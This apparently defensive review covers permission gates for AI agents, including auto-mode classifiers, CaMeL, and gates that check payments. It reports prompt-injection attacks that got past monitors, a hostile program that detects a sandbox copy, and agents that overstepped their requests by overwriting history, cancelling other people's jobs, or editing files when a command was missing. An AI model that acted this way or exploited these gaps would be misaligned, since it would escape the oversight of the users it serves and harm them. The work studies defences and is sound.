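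In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treated the request as permission, although it didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

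In these cases the permission was genuine, but the classifier treated it as covering more than it did. This matters for any gate that has to interpret permission. A payment gate that read "sort out the supplier's invoices" in the buyer's messages could make the same mistake as auto mode. LeanGuard avoids the problem by tying each confirmation to one exact action.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness independently of Anthropic in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests about jobs, files, code branches and running services. Each request had a definite correct answer, but the agent could easily do more than it was asked. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered one job, but jobs with similar names belonged to other tickets or other people. The agent attempted 142 unauthorised actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0 per cent).

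Fifty-one of those were file edits, which the second tier lets through without consulting the classifier. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. The classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it (70.3 per cent) and blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (31.9 per cent). Ji and colleagues stress that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets right next to permitted ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the environment.

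The correct answers in this test followed a simple rule that the ticket, the owner and the environment must all match the request. Code could easily apply that rule once something had extracted those three fields from the user's sentence. The classifier understood sentences but had no list of who owned what, because Anthropic withholds from it the results that would contain one. The test is therefore stronger evidence against this model, given this information, than against judgement in general.

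Anthropic's advice reflects the error rates. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Some customers also avoid relying on the classifier alone for high-risk work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who goes back to checking every call by hand when he works on live systems. At another company, engineers use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands and let the classifier decide the rest.

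### Judging effects

Supporters of model gates say that a model can judge what a command does, not just how it looks. Auto mode's instructions tell the model to do this, but it can judge only the effects it can infer from what it receives. If the harm is inside a program already in the project, the model can't infer it from the user's message or the command.

Wu and colleagues compared several gates on two sets of tasks. In the 682 tasks of the first set, doing the obvious thing causes some harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. In the 102 tasks of the second set, an ordinary-looking tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task in the second set has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so a gate that blocks the twin has made a false refusal.

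| Gate | Harm, first set | Harm, hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| CARE, mostly fixed rules | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode with a substitute model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE applies rules about syntax, file paths and origin, and consults a language model only when the rules can't settle a case. On the first set, CARE and auto mode differed by about one task in 682. This counts against the view that judgement beats rules whenever requests are open-ended. However, Wu and colleagues didn't test the product that Anthropic ships. They replaced the model behind the classifier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent.

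Wu and colleagues' own gate, Caper, also relies on a language model. It first runs the agent's command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make. The model then decides whether those effects fall within the user's request. In one case a user asked for a routine database update, and Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The model blocked the command and Caper discarded the copy. The agent then made a backup and did the update safely.

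Giving the same model the report reduced the share of harmless twins it blocked from 61.8 to 1.0 per cent, and harm fell from 17.6 to 7.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues then replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and approving model, and harm from hidden tools fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Since the model did not change, the gain came from better evidence.

This is probably the best evidence for a model's judgement in any of these experiments. A fixed rule could also use the report, for example by refusing any command that shrinks a database, but some updates are supposed to shrink one. Telling whether the shrinkage is part of the task requires understanding the task. But neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper worked, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile program might detect the sealed copy and behave well until it was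 outside.

### Codex Auto-review and deliberate attacks

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access. Under Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode, a separate agent reviews Codex's requests to go beyond these limits, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, switching it on changes only who reviews the requests, not the limits themselves.

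Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. A person reviewing them would have been interrupted 720 times. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In a separate sample, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved. People click "approve" readily, so this does not show that all of those requests were harmless. On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of the main kinds of prompt injection. Red-teamers (people and programs assigned to attack a system) still misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a gate of this kind ever to give firm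 guarantees. They write that, compared with traditional security, it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

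This comparison is weaker evidence about the gates than it appears, because nearly all the resistance in the latest Claude models came from the agents themselves. With the gate switched off, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Codex did worse in the comparison, but its results are better evidence that these safeguards work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 per cent under Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent.

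Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so neither product faced attacks made for it. Ten runs of one scenario also test only one attack. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read programming blog, hoped that the Claude results were right but asked for more independent confirmation.

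Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Opus 5 in auto mode had run an attacker's code after reading a hostile web page. The attack worked in three or four of five attempts, depending on the configuration, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had got through, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier now caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across the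 shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. As with Caper, much of the improvement seems to have come from better information.

### Protecting users from their own agents

Auto mode protects a user from that user's own agent, whereas the supplier's agent works for a different principal.

Auto mode treats the user's messages as the source of authority. In *Ajar* (2026), researchers instructed Claude Code to propose particular actions so that they could record the gate's verdicts. When they put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, auto mode allowed some of the actions and refused others. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they presented. That is defensible when the user owns the computer, but it would be disastrous for a payment gate to give a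 supplier's message the same authority.

Anthropic found a small version of this problem in handovers between agents. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user said. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

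A buyer who copied the design exactly would give the classifier the buyer's own instructions and the bare request to pay $40,000, but not the supplier's letter. The letter could not influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also could not judge whether the burst pipe was an emergency, which was the reason for using a model. If the buyer includes the letter, the model can make that judgement, but the supplier's agent can use the letter to try to persuade it. None of the measurements of auto mode covers this second arrangement.

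## The case for dividing the decision between model and code

A buyer can let a model read a supplier's letter without letting the model release the money. Supporters of a divided gate give the model the tasks that require reading, such as finding the invoice number in a badly scanned document or working out what the supplier wants. Code then establishes the facts and sets limits that apply however the model interprets the letter. The reason for the limits is Microsoft's rule of thumb that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can bring about anything an agent can do for its user.

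### CaMeL

The strictest form of the idea is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. It builds on Willison's older "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model can act and another reads untrusted text. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

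Suppose the purchasing manager tells an agent of this kind to check the supplier's request and pay the invoice if the policy allows it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes CaMeL's design in enough detail to trace how the request would be handled.

1. A privileged model reads the manager's instruction and nothing from the supplier. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the request, extracts the invoice number, amount and account, looks up the order and pays if everything matches.
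2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and the letter and stores them as variables, so the privileged model never sees them.
3. When the program needs something from the letter, the interpreter calls a quarantined model. This model reads the text and returns the values, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The tags carry over to anything computed from that value.
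5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the call, its arguments and their tags. The function returns "allow" or "deny".

A hidden line in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The line can still change a value that the quarantined model returns, such as the account number, and whether the payment goes through then depends on the policy in the fifth step. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, the policy for outgoing email requires a trusted subject and body but doesn't restrict the recipient's address. The message passes even though the address came from an untrusted email and is correctly tagged as untrusted. A payment policy that didn't restrict the account number would likewise let $40,000 go to whatever account the invoice named.

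CaMeL's main guarantee is also weaker for a gate than for a general assistant. Untrusted data can't add steps to the program, but it can determine which existing branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach. But a gate's program has two branches that matter, "pay" and "refuse", and a dishonest petitioner only wants to steer it to "pay". So the protection has to come from the facts that decide the branch.

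### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents talk to each other. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent's privileged model treated that message as its user's instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider.

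Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part holds instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. They tested five models against a fixed set of 949 attack cases. On average the attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. They configured no policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

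Multi-CaMeL treats the instructions one agent gives another as trusted, which makes sense inside a single company. But the supplier's agent works for someone else, so everything it sends to the buyer's gate should be treated as data. If the gate took the supplier's request as its instruction, the supplier would in effect be writing the gate's program.

The separation makes agents less useful. The privileged model has to write code to handle a document it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of the format in advance. On 112 professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

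Production systems have so far borrowed parts of this design. A 2026 SC Media article reported that no production-grade implementation of CaMeL existed and no mainstream agent product, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted it. In December 2025, *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (Gülen, 2025) reported on a related safeguard that Google had announced for its Chrome browser. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which Google describes as partly inspired by CaMeL, checks the browsing agent's proposed actions. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it.

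Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, included FIDES, a system closer to CaMeL's tags. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Code then enforces the policy before a sensitive tool runs.

### Four ways to divide the $40,000 decision

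A gate can be simpler than CaMeL because it answers the same question every time. A person can write its program once, so the gate needs no privileged model. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose defences deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". That restriction is a serious loss in an assistant, but matters less in a payment gate because it has only one task.

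Suppose the supplier is not on the small-business register this time, so early payment depends on whether the burst pipe counts as an emergency. The other five lines of the buyer's policy still apply.

In the design closest to CaMeL, the model extracts fields and code decides. The model reads the invoice and letter and fills in a form with the invoice number, amount, account and grounds for early payment. Each field accepts only a number, an identifier or a choice from a short list, so a hidden command can't reach the code as prose. The code then compares the form with the buyer's records. If hidden text makes the model return the impostor's account, it won't match the account on file and the gate refuses the request. If hidden text makes the model return the account on file when the invoice names another, the money goes to the real supplier.

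The box for grounds is different because the code has no record to compare it with. If the code accepts "emergency" as a fact, the supplier can get past line 5 by persuading the model, as it could if the model alone decided that line. The code should instead ask an employee when it sees that entry. This design spares the buyer some typing and some refusals over badly formatted documents, but an employee still has to decide whether a burst pipe is an emergency.

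Another design runs the code first and approves a payment only if the written rules permit it and the model doesn't object. A persuasive letter therefore can't overturn a refusal by the code. Suppose the rules stop 90 of 100 bad requests, and the model normally catches half of the remaining ten, so five get through. If a skilled liar fools the model every time, ten get through, the same number as with the rules alone. The design can also delay honest suppliers. If the model wrongly refuses 3 per cent of 1,000 good requests that satisfy the rules, 30 of them have to wait. Nor can this design grant the burst-pipe exception until an employee has recorded an emergency, because the rules don't permit the payment before then. Once someone has recorded it, the model might still detect that the pipe was in a building the supplier left last year.

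A buyer who wants the model to decide on the exception can show it only verified fields. Code might query the supplier's insurer, at an address the buyer already had, about whether there is an open claim for water damage at the warehouse. The model would then decide whether the insurer's answer, the order and the due date amount to an emergency under the policy, without seeing the supplier's letter. Caper, the gate that ran commands in a sealed copy first, improved its model's decisions by giving it similar evidence. Auto mode also hides the agent's prose but doesn't replace it with verified records, which is why it couldn't determine whose job "abc123" was.

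Information in the buyer's database shouldn't count as verified just because it is stored there. A supplier may have written its own company name or the description of its goods, and either field could contain a hidden instruction. The buyer also has to know in advance which facts could matter. If it has no way to confirm that a pipe burst, for example, the model will have nothing to judge.

The remaining design limits how an approval can be used after it is given. Line 6 of the buyer's policy already ties an approval to one exact payment and lets it work only once, as LeanGuard does. The buyer can also make each approval expire, say at five o'clock the same day, and have the code that sends money check the time. Then an approval from Monday can't release money on Friday, when the buyer may already know that the goods were faulty.

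Binding an approval to an action doesn't make the approval correct. Louck and colleagues had earlier designed a scheme that ties an agent's purchase to what its user authorised. It stops attacks that tamper with the signed record of the user's wishes. But when a seller's false claim leads the agent to choose the wrong product, the record is still consistent, and the scheme only limits how much the agent can spend. For the buyer, that limit would be one wrong payment of $40,000. The binding works with any of the other designs, and there seems to be little reason to leave it out.

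### Who may say what about whom

CaMeL's tags show where a value came from. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck and colleagues argue that a gate should check more specifically whether the speaker is entitled to make that claim about that subject, which they call standing. A software publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to announce that a competitor has abandoned another package. Code can check the publisher's standing without knowing whether the competitor has abandoned the package.

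A claim has four parts: the speaker s, the subject u, the kind of fact p and the value v. The rule is

ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise,

where AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform has designated to state facts of that kind. The value v doesn't affect the answer, because the rule decides entitlement and not truth.

In the earlier example, the impostor wrote that the buyer's finance director had agreed to a new account. That claim is inadmissible, however convincing, because the speaker is the supplier, or someone posing as it, and the subject is the buyer. A supplier's claim to be a small business is admissible because the supplier is talking about itself. Accepting such claims works for product descriptions, which are meant to be self-descriptions, but is too permissive for a payment gate. For any fact that releases money, the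 buyer should drop the s = u condition, which admits speakers' claims about themselves, and accept only the designated source: the register for small-business status, the warehouse for deliveries, a named employee for emergencies. Line 5 of the payment policy already works this way.

Louck and colleagues compared their check with CaMeL on 131 false claims about competitors that had misled undefended agents, and on 348 honest pairs of packages. CaMeL comes with no policies for choosing software, so they wrote three. The strict one stopped every attack but also refused all 348 honest choices, because package names have to come from the catalogue, which is untrusted. The two looser policies stopped no attacks. Each false claim was tagged with its true source, so CaMeL had no grounds to block it. The standing check, followed by deletion of the offending sentence, stopped 130 attacks and changed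 none of the honest choices. On thirteen other models, deleting the sentence left about 10 per cent of the successful attacks working.

They also tried leaving the decision to the model and labeling each description with its publisher's name, but the attack still worked 72 times out of 72. The model repeated the attribution but still relied on the claim. A general warning that descriptions were unverified reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. This is some of the clearest evidence for having code act on a claim's source, though it comes from a single small Google model.

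### A gate that accepts the right words

Using code to guard a gate doesn't make the gate hard to manipulate if the code bases its decision on the petitioner's prose. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, built a gatekeeper that stands in for a sceptical executive at a cryptocurrency fund. Sales agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ask it for a meeting. A state machine, which is code that moves between a fixed set of statuses, decides whether each message earns a rejection, a trap or a meeting. A language model then writes a reply to suit that status but plays no part in the decision.

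The state machine decides by matching words. In the basic scenario, a message succeeds if it contains one phrase from a list about overworked analysts and another from a list about outside research help. Agents using ordinary sales tactics got no meetings in five runs, while agents with written principles that nudged them towards the right themes got a meeting in three of ten runs.

A harder scenario required more terms. In all fifteen runs, the gatekeeper set a trap by demanding that the agents follow a link their principles forbade. In five runs the agents had no means of recovery, and all five failed. In the other ten, code discarded the agents' side of the conversation and sent a fixed message assembled from the word list. The gatekeeper accepted it all ten times. It still had the earlier exchanges in memory and had classed the conversation as one to exploit, but the state machine checks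 for the winning words before it uses either.

A petitioner that has the list can copy words from it. The gate fails the test for judgment integrity, since adding a few words changes the decision without changing the offer. A payment gate that released money for any letter containing "burst pipe" and "emergency" would have the same fault. By contrast, an impostor who obtained the buyer's six-line policy would learn that the account must match the one on file, but his account still wouldn't match.

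The model that writes the replies could also reveal the list. In the harder scenario, its instructions described the winning conditions in plain English. In two of 105 replies, the model repeated wording from those private instructions, and code replaced each with a stock sentence. A buyer who wants a model to write polite refusals should give it the reason for the refusal but not the rest of the policy.

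Nakatsu and Wang published the word list and wrote the fixed message to satisfy it. They say the experiment tests whether agents can carry out a known strategy. It therefore doesn't show how easily a petitioner could discover a secret list, and it wasn't a proposal for guarding money.

### Objections to a divided gate

One objection to this approach is that the extraction step is itself a model reading hostile text, which the division was supposed to avoid. The standing check needs that step to turn prose into a speaker, a subject and a claim. Louck and colleagues used one model to find claims and a second step to mark the sentence for deletion. The second step failed even though no attacker had targeted it. The text it was examining included the shopping agent's own task, and it started carrying out that task. After the researchers told it to ignore the task, it deleted the user's selection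 criterion in 6 of 28 removals. They fixed this by changing the layout of the input.

Supporters can reply that a misreading does limited damage when code checks the result against a record. It can cause a refusal, or payment of a different invoice that the buyer also owes. But code can't check a field this way if there is no record to compare it with. Qu and colleagues similarly credit CaMeL with fully protecting instructions and the flow of data but not judgment. A slanted document can still distort a model's assessment without causing any forbidden action. For example, if the buyer's code pays whenever the model scores an emergency above seven out of ten, the supplier's agent can try to inflate that score even if the rest of the system is secure.

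A model that can only refuse can still do harm, because some attackers want a refusal. A rival might circulate a document claiming that the supplier is under investigation, hoping that the buyer's model will read it and hold up the $40,000. Something similar happened by accident in one of the standing experiments, where Louck and colleagues left a false claim about a competitor in place and surrounded it with a note saying that nobody had verified it. In the three cases out of 72 where the attack still succeeded, the agent mistook the note for an official warning about the honest package.

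The buyer could apply the standing rule here too and keep rivals' claims away from the refusing model, but that would also exclude honest warnings. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their check would suppress a developer's true report that someone else's package is vulnerable, unless the platform had designated that developer a security authority. A cruder protection is to let the model block only early payment. Once the invoice fell due, the code would pay it or pass it to a person. A rival could then delay payment by at most thirty days, plus any time the person took.

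Dividing the decision also helps little when the code and the model rely on the same false input, just as a gate adds little when it shares the other agents' mistakes. For example, a forged warehouse receipt satisfies line 3 and reaches the model labelled as verified, which might make the model more confident than the letter alone would have.

Two models can also miss the same errors. Nakatsu and Wang had Gemini write its own recovery messages and had a second instance review them. The reviewer approved four of the five messages, but all five failed a word check slightly stricter than the gatekeeper's. A second check on the $40,000 adds the most protection when it uses a different source, such as the carrier's delivery record, which the supplier's agent would have to forge separately.

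## Whether a model can discount a claim it cannot verify

The supplier's letter about the burst pipe takes almost no effort to write, and a dishonest supplier could send the same one. It can still be useful evidence, depending on how much more often honest petitioners send such letters than dishonest ones do.

### What an ideal gate would do

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

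odds after = odds before × P(evidence | honest) / P(evidence | dishonest).

Suppose 95 per cent of the agents that ask for early payment are honest. The odds that a petitioner is honest are then 19 to 1 before the gate reads anything. Suppose also that 60 per cent of honest petitioners plead urgency and 90 per cent of dishonest ones do. An ideal gate would treat a plea of urgency as a slight reason for suspicion and multiply the odds by 60/90, which lowers them to about 12.7 to 1.

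Next, the gate checks the buyer's own records for a matching purchase order. Suppose it finds one for 90 per cent of honest petitioners and 2 per cent of dishonest ones. The fraction is 45, so finding an order raises the original odds, 19 to 1, to 855 to 1. A copy of the order attached by the petitioner is much weaker evidence because it is easy to forge. Perhaps 80 per cent of dishonest petitioners would attach one, and the odds would then rise only to about 21 to 1.

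The odds that a supplier is honest must be high enough to justify the cost of a mistake. If the buyer would lose $40,000 by paying a fraudster and $400 in goodwill by delaying an honest supplier, the gate should pay only when those odds are better than 100 to 1. With these numbers, the verified order determines the decision, and the plea and the attached copy make no difference.

The percentages would also change once petitioners learned how the gate behaved. If pleas of urgency began to succeed, nearly every petitioner would make one, honest or not, and the fraction would approach 1. A claim that anyone can easily make, whether or not it is true, should therefore have little effect on the gate's decision in either direction.

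To reason like this, a model gate has to identify which claims somebody has checked and give the others little weight, and models often fail at both.

### Losing the word "unverified"

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when a claim of authorization reaches a gate without the warning that nobody has verified it. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable with authorization but risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a company's analytics, and 16 harmless ones. Each request came with one of four notes. The first made no claim about authorization. The second attributed a claim of authorization to a planning agent and marked it as unverified. The third was a bare statement that the action was authorized, and the fourth was the same statement marked as verified.

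Hu tested eleven models as the gate. For nine of them, Hu read the probability of approval directly from the model's output. The other two ran on hosted services that don't provide this probability, so Hu sampled five answers to each request instead. The table gives average approval of the risky requests for six of the eleven models.

| Model | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
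|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the warning that a claim was unverified raised approval from 5 to 60 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. Both models then gave the claim as much weight as a verified one. Even with the warning, Qwen2.5-3B approved 99 per cent of requests that included a claim, compared with 4 per cent of those that did not. It seems to have responded to the word "authorized" and ignored the warning.

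In Hu's tests on two existing collections of harmful requests, models approved more requests when given an unchecked claim that named its source, for instance a supervisor. Across nine models, approval of harmful prompts rose from 15.6 per cent with no claim to 29.8 per cent with such a claim, and approval of unsafe tool calls rose from 53.0 to 73.5 per cent. When the note said outright that the claim was unverified, the figures were 22.5 and 62.9 per cent, still higher than with no claim. These results partly answer a possible defence of the models that trusted a bare claim with no named source, which is that the claim might have come from a reliable record.

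(Auto mode's errors about consent were different, because the user really had given permission and the classifier stretched it. Nobody had authorized anything here.)

Hu calls the loss of the warning "verification-status laundering". It can happen without an attacker, because agents often pass on a summary of what they have read, or store a shortened version in memory, and the warning is easy to drop. Models that summarised text lost it in 10 to 13 per cent of the outputs Hu audited. Models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36 to 90 per cent, depending on the model.

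Hu then connected the parts. One model summarised the request, another compressed the summary, and a third decided.

| Deciding model | Risky requests approved: warning intact | After summary and storage | Harmless requests refused: warning intact | After summary and storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

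With the warning, Qwen2.5-14B (last row) refused every request, including the harmless ones, so its perfect record on risky requests did not reflect judgement. Without the warning, it approved every harmless request and more than half of the risky ones.

Even when Hu substituted a summariser that kept the warning's wording 98 per cent of the time, two deciding models approved 48 and 43 per cent of the risky requests. The summaries tended to present the authorization as the main point and add at the end that verification was not available, and the deciding models gave that warning little weight. Putting the warning in a labelled data field did not reliably protect it, since one summariser preserved the field in more than 80 per cent of cases but another did so in only 10 per cent.

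Hu tried the obvious remedy of instructing six models to accept authorization only if someone had verified it, and otherwise to refuse the request or pass it to someone else. The missing warning then no longer affected the decisions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but its effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B grew. Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many harmless requests whose authorization was marked as verified.

Most of these models are poor proxies for the models a buyer would use today. The nine that Hu ran locally are small, and ten of the eleven date from 2024. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much newer and showed the largest jump, from 6 to 98.5 per cent, so newer models can still have the problem.

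Hu recommends storing each claim's verification status separately from the text so that the gate can read it directly, but did not build such a system. Line 6 of the buyer's policy already works this way, because it checks the buyer's own records for the approval.

### Strict gates and discerning gates

Qwen2.5-14B refused everything, so it made no false approvals, which shows why one can't judge a gate by that measure alone. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates how well a gate tells valid requests from invalid ones from how strict it is.

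Imagine that each request leaves the gate with some degree of conviction that the justification is valid. Valid justifications produce more conviction on average, but there is a lot of variation, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The gate approves whenever its conviction exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of valid justifications it approves and F the share of forged ones. If the curves have the same width, then

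d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve (z of 50 per cent is 0, and z of 90 per cent is about 1.28). The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so a gate with a d′ of 0 can't tell valid from forged at all. The second, c, locates the threshold. It is negative for a gate that approves readily and positive for a strict one.

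Suppose one payment gate approves 90 per cent of valid justifications and 30 per cent of forged ones, while another approves 60 and 7 per cent. The two gates discriminate about equally well, since the first has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8, and the second has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.48, or about 1.7. They differ mainly in their threshold, c, which is −0.4 for the first gate and +0.6 for the second. If the first gate raised its threshold until it approved only 7 per cent of forgeries, it would approve about 63 per cent of valid justifications, slightly more than the second gate does.

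A stricter gate may still be worthwhile. Out of 950 valid requests and 50 forged ones, the first gate pays 855 valid and 15 forged, while the second pays 570 valid and between 3 and 4 forged. The second gate therefore delays 25 more honest suppliers for each additional forgery it stops. That is worthwhile under the earlier assumption that a fraud costs a hundred times as much as a delay. But the buyer could have had nearly the same result by adjusting the first gate, so the result doesn't show that the second gate is better at telling valid requests from forged ones.

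### Seven models under pressure

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this analysis to seven models from four developers. They first found questions in law, medicine, science and mathematics that each model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some wrongly. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer where the model had been right and the right answer where it had been wrong. Giving in counts towards H when the user is right and towards F when the user is wrong.

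The user tried one kind of pressure per conversation: plain disagreement, a claim of expertise, a citation, or repetition of the same answer. The citations named a real textbook when the user was right and an invented one when the user was wrong. No message gave an argument or reported what the textbook said, so the model had nothing new to check.

| Model | Gave in to claimed expertise: user wrong | User right | d′ | Gave in to a citation: user wrong | User right | d′ |
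|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% | 56% | 1.7 | 14% | 70% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 1.8 | 14% | 67% | 1.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 88% | 0.8 | 74% | 86% | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66% | 88% | 0.7 | 81% | 91% | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% | 0.6 | 78% | 86% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.5 | 97% | 93% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% | n/a | 96% | 98% | n/a |

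Llama gave in to almost everybody, so its d′ would be meaningless. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to invented textbooks about as often as to real ones, and its negative d′ is within the range of chance. Only OpenAI's two GPT-6 models discriminated well. GPT-6 Luna's rates for claimed expertise are almost exactly those of the strict payment gate in the example. When the user only repeated the answer, Luna gave in to 83 per cent of users who were right and 25 per cent of those who were wrong, close to the lax gate's rates. The kind of pressure changed Luna's threshold but hardly affected its discrimination.

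Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. More forceful wording did little to make models give in. Human raters scored each message for pressure, and only Ministral 14B gave in more often as the score rose, while the GPT-6 models gave in less often. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that models can dismiss threats more easily than false claims.

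The GPT-6 results probably overstate how well a model would guard a payment gate. A model that doubts a user's answer to a mathematics problem can work the problem again, and some of the measured discrimination must come from doing so. But a model guarding a payment gate cannot work out by reasoning whether a lorry arrived on Tuesday. The textbook results are also harder to interpret because a model may have recognised the real textbooks.

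Basta and colleagues also tested decisions to act. Each model played a customer-support agent that was allowed to change the email address on an account only when a system message reported that the user had passed verification. The users applied similar pressure, and some also claimed that everyone they had asked agreed with them. Five models, including both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and Llama, never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98 per cent of verified requests. Llama therefore followed a plain rule about verification under pressure, even though it had given up nearly every correct answer in the earlier test.

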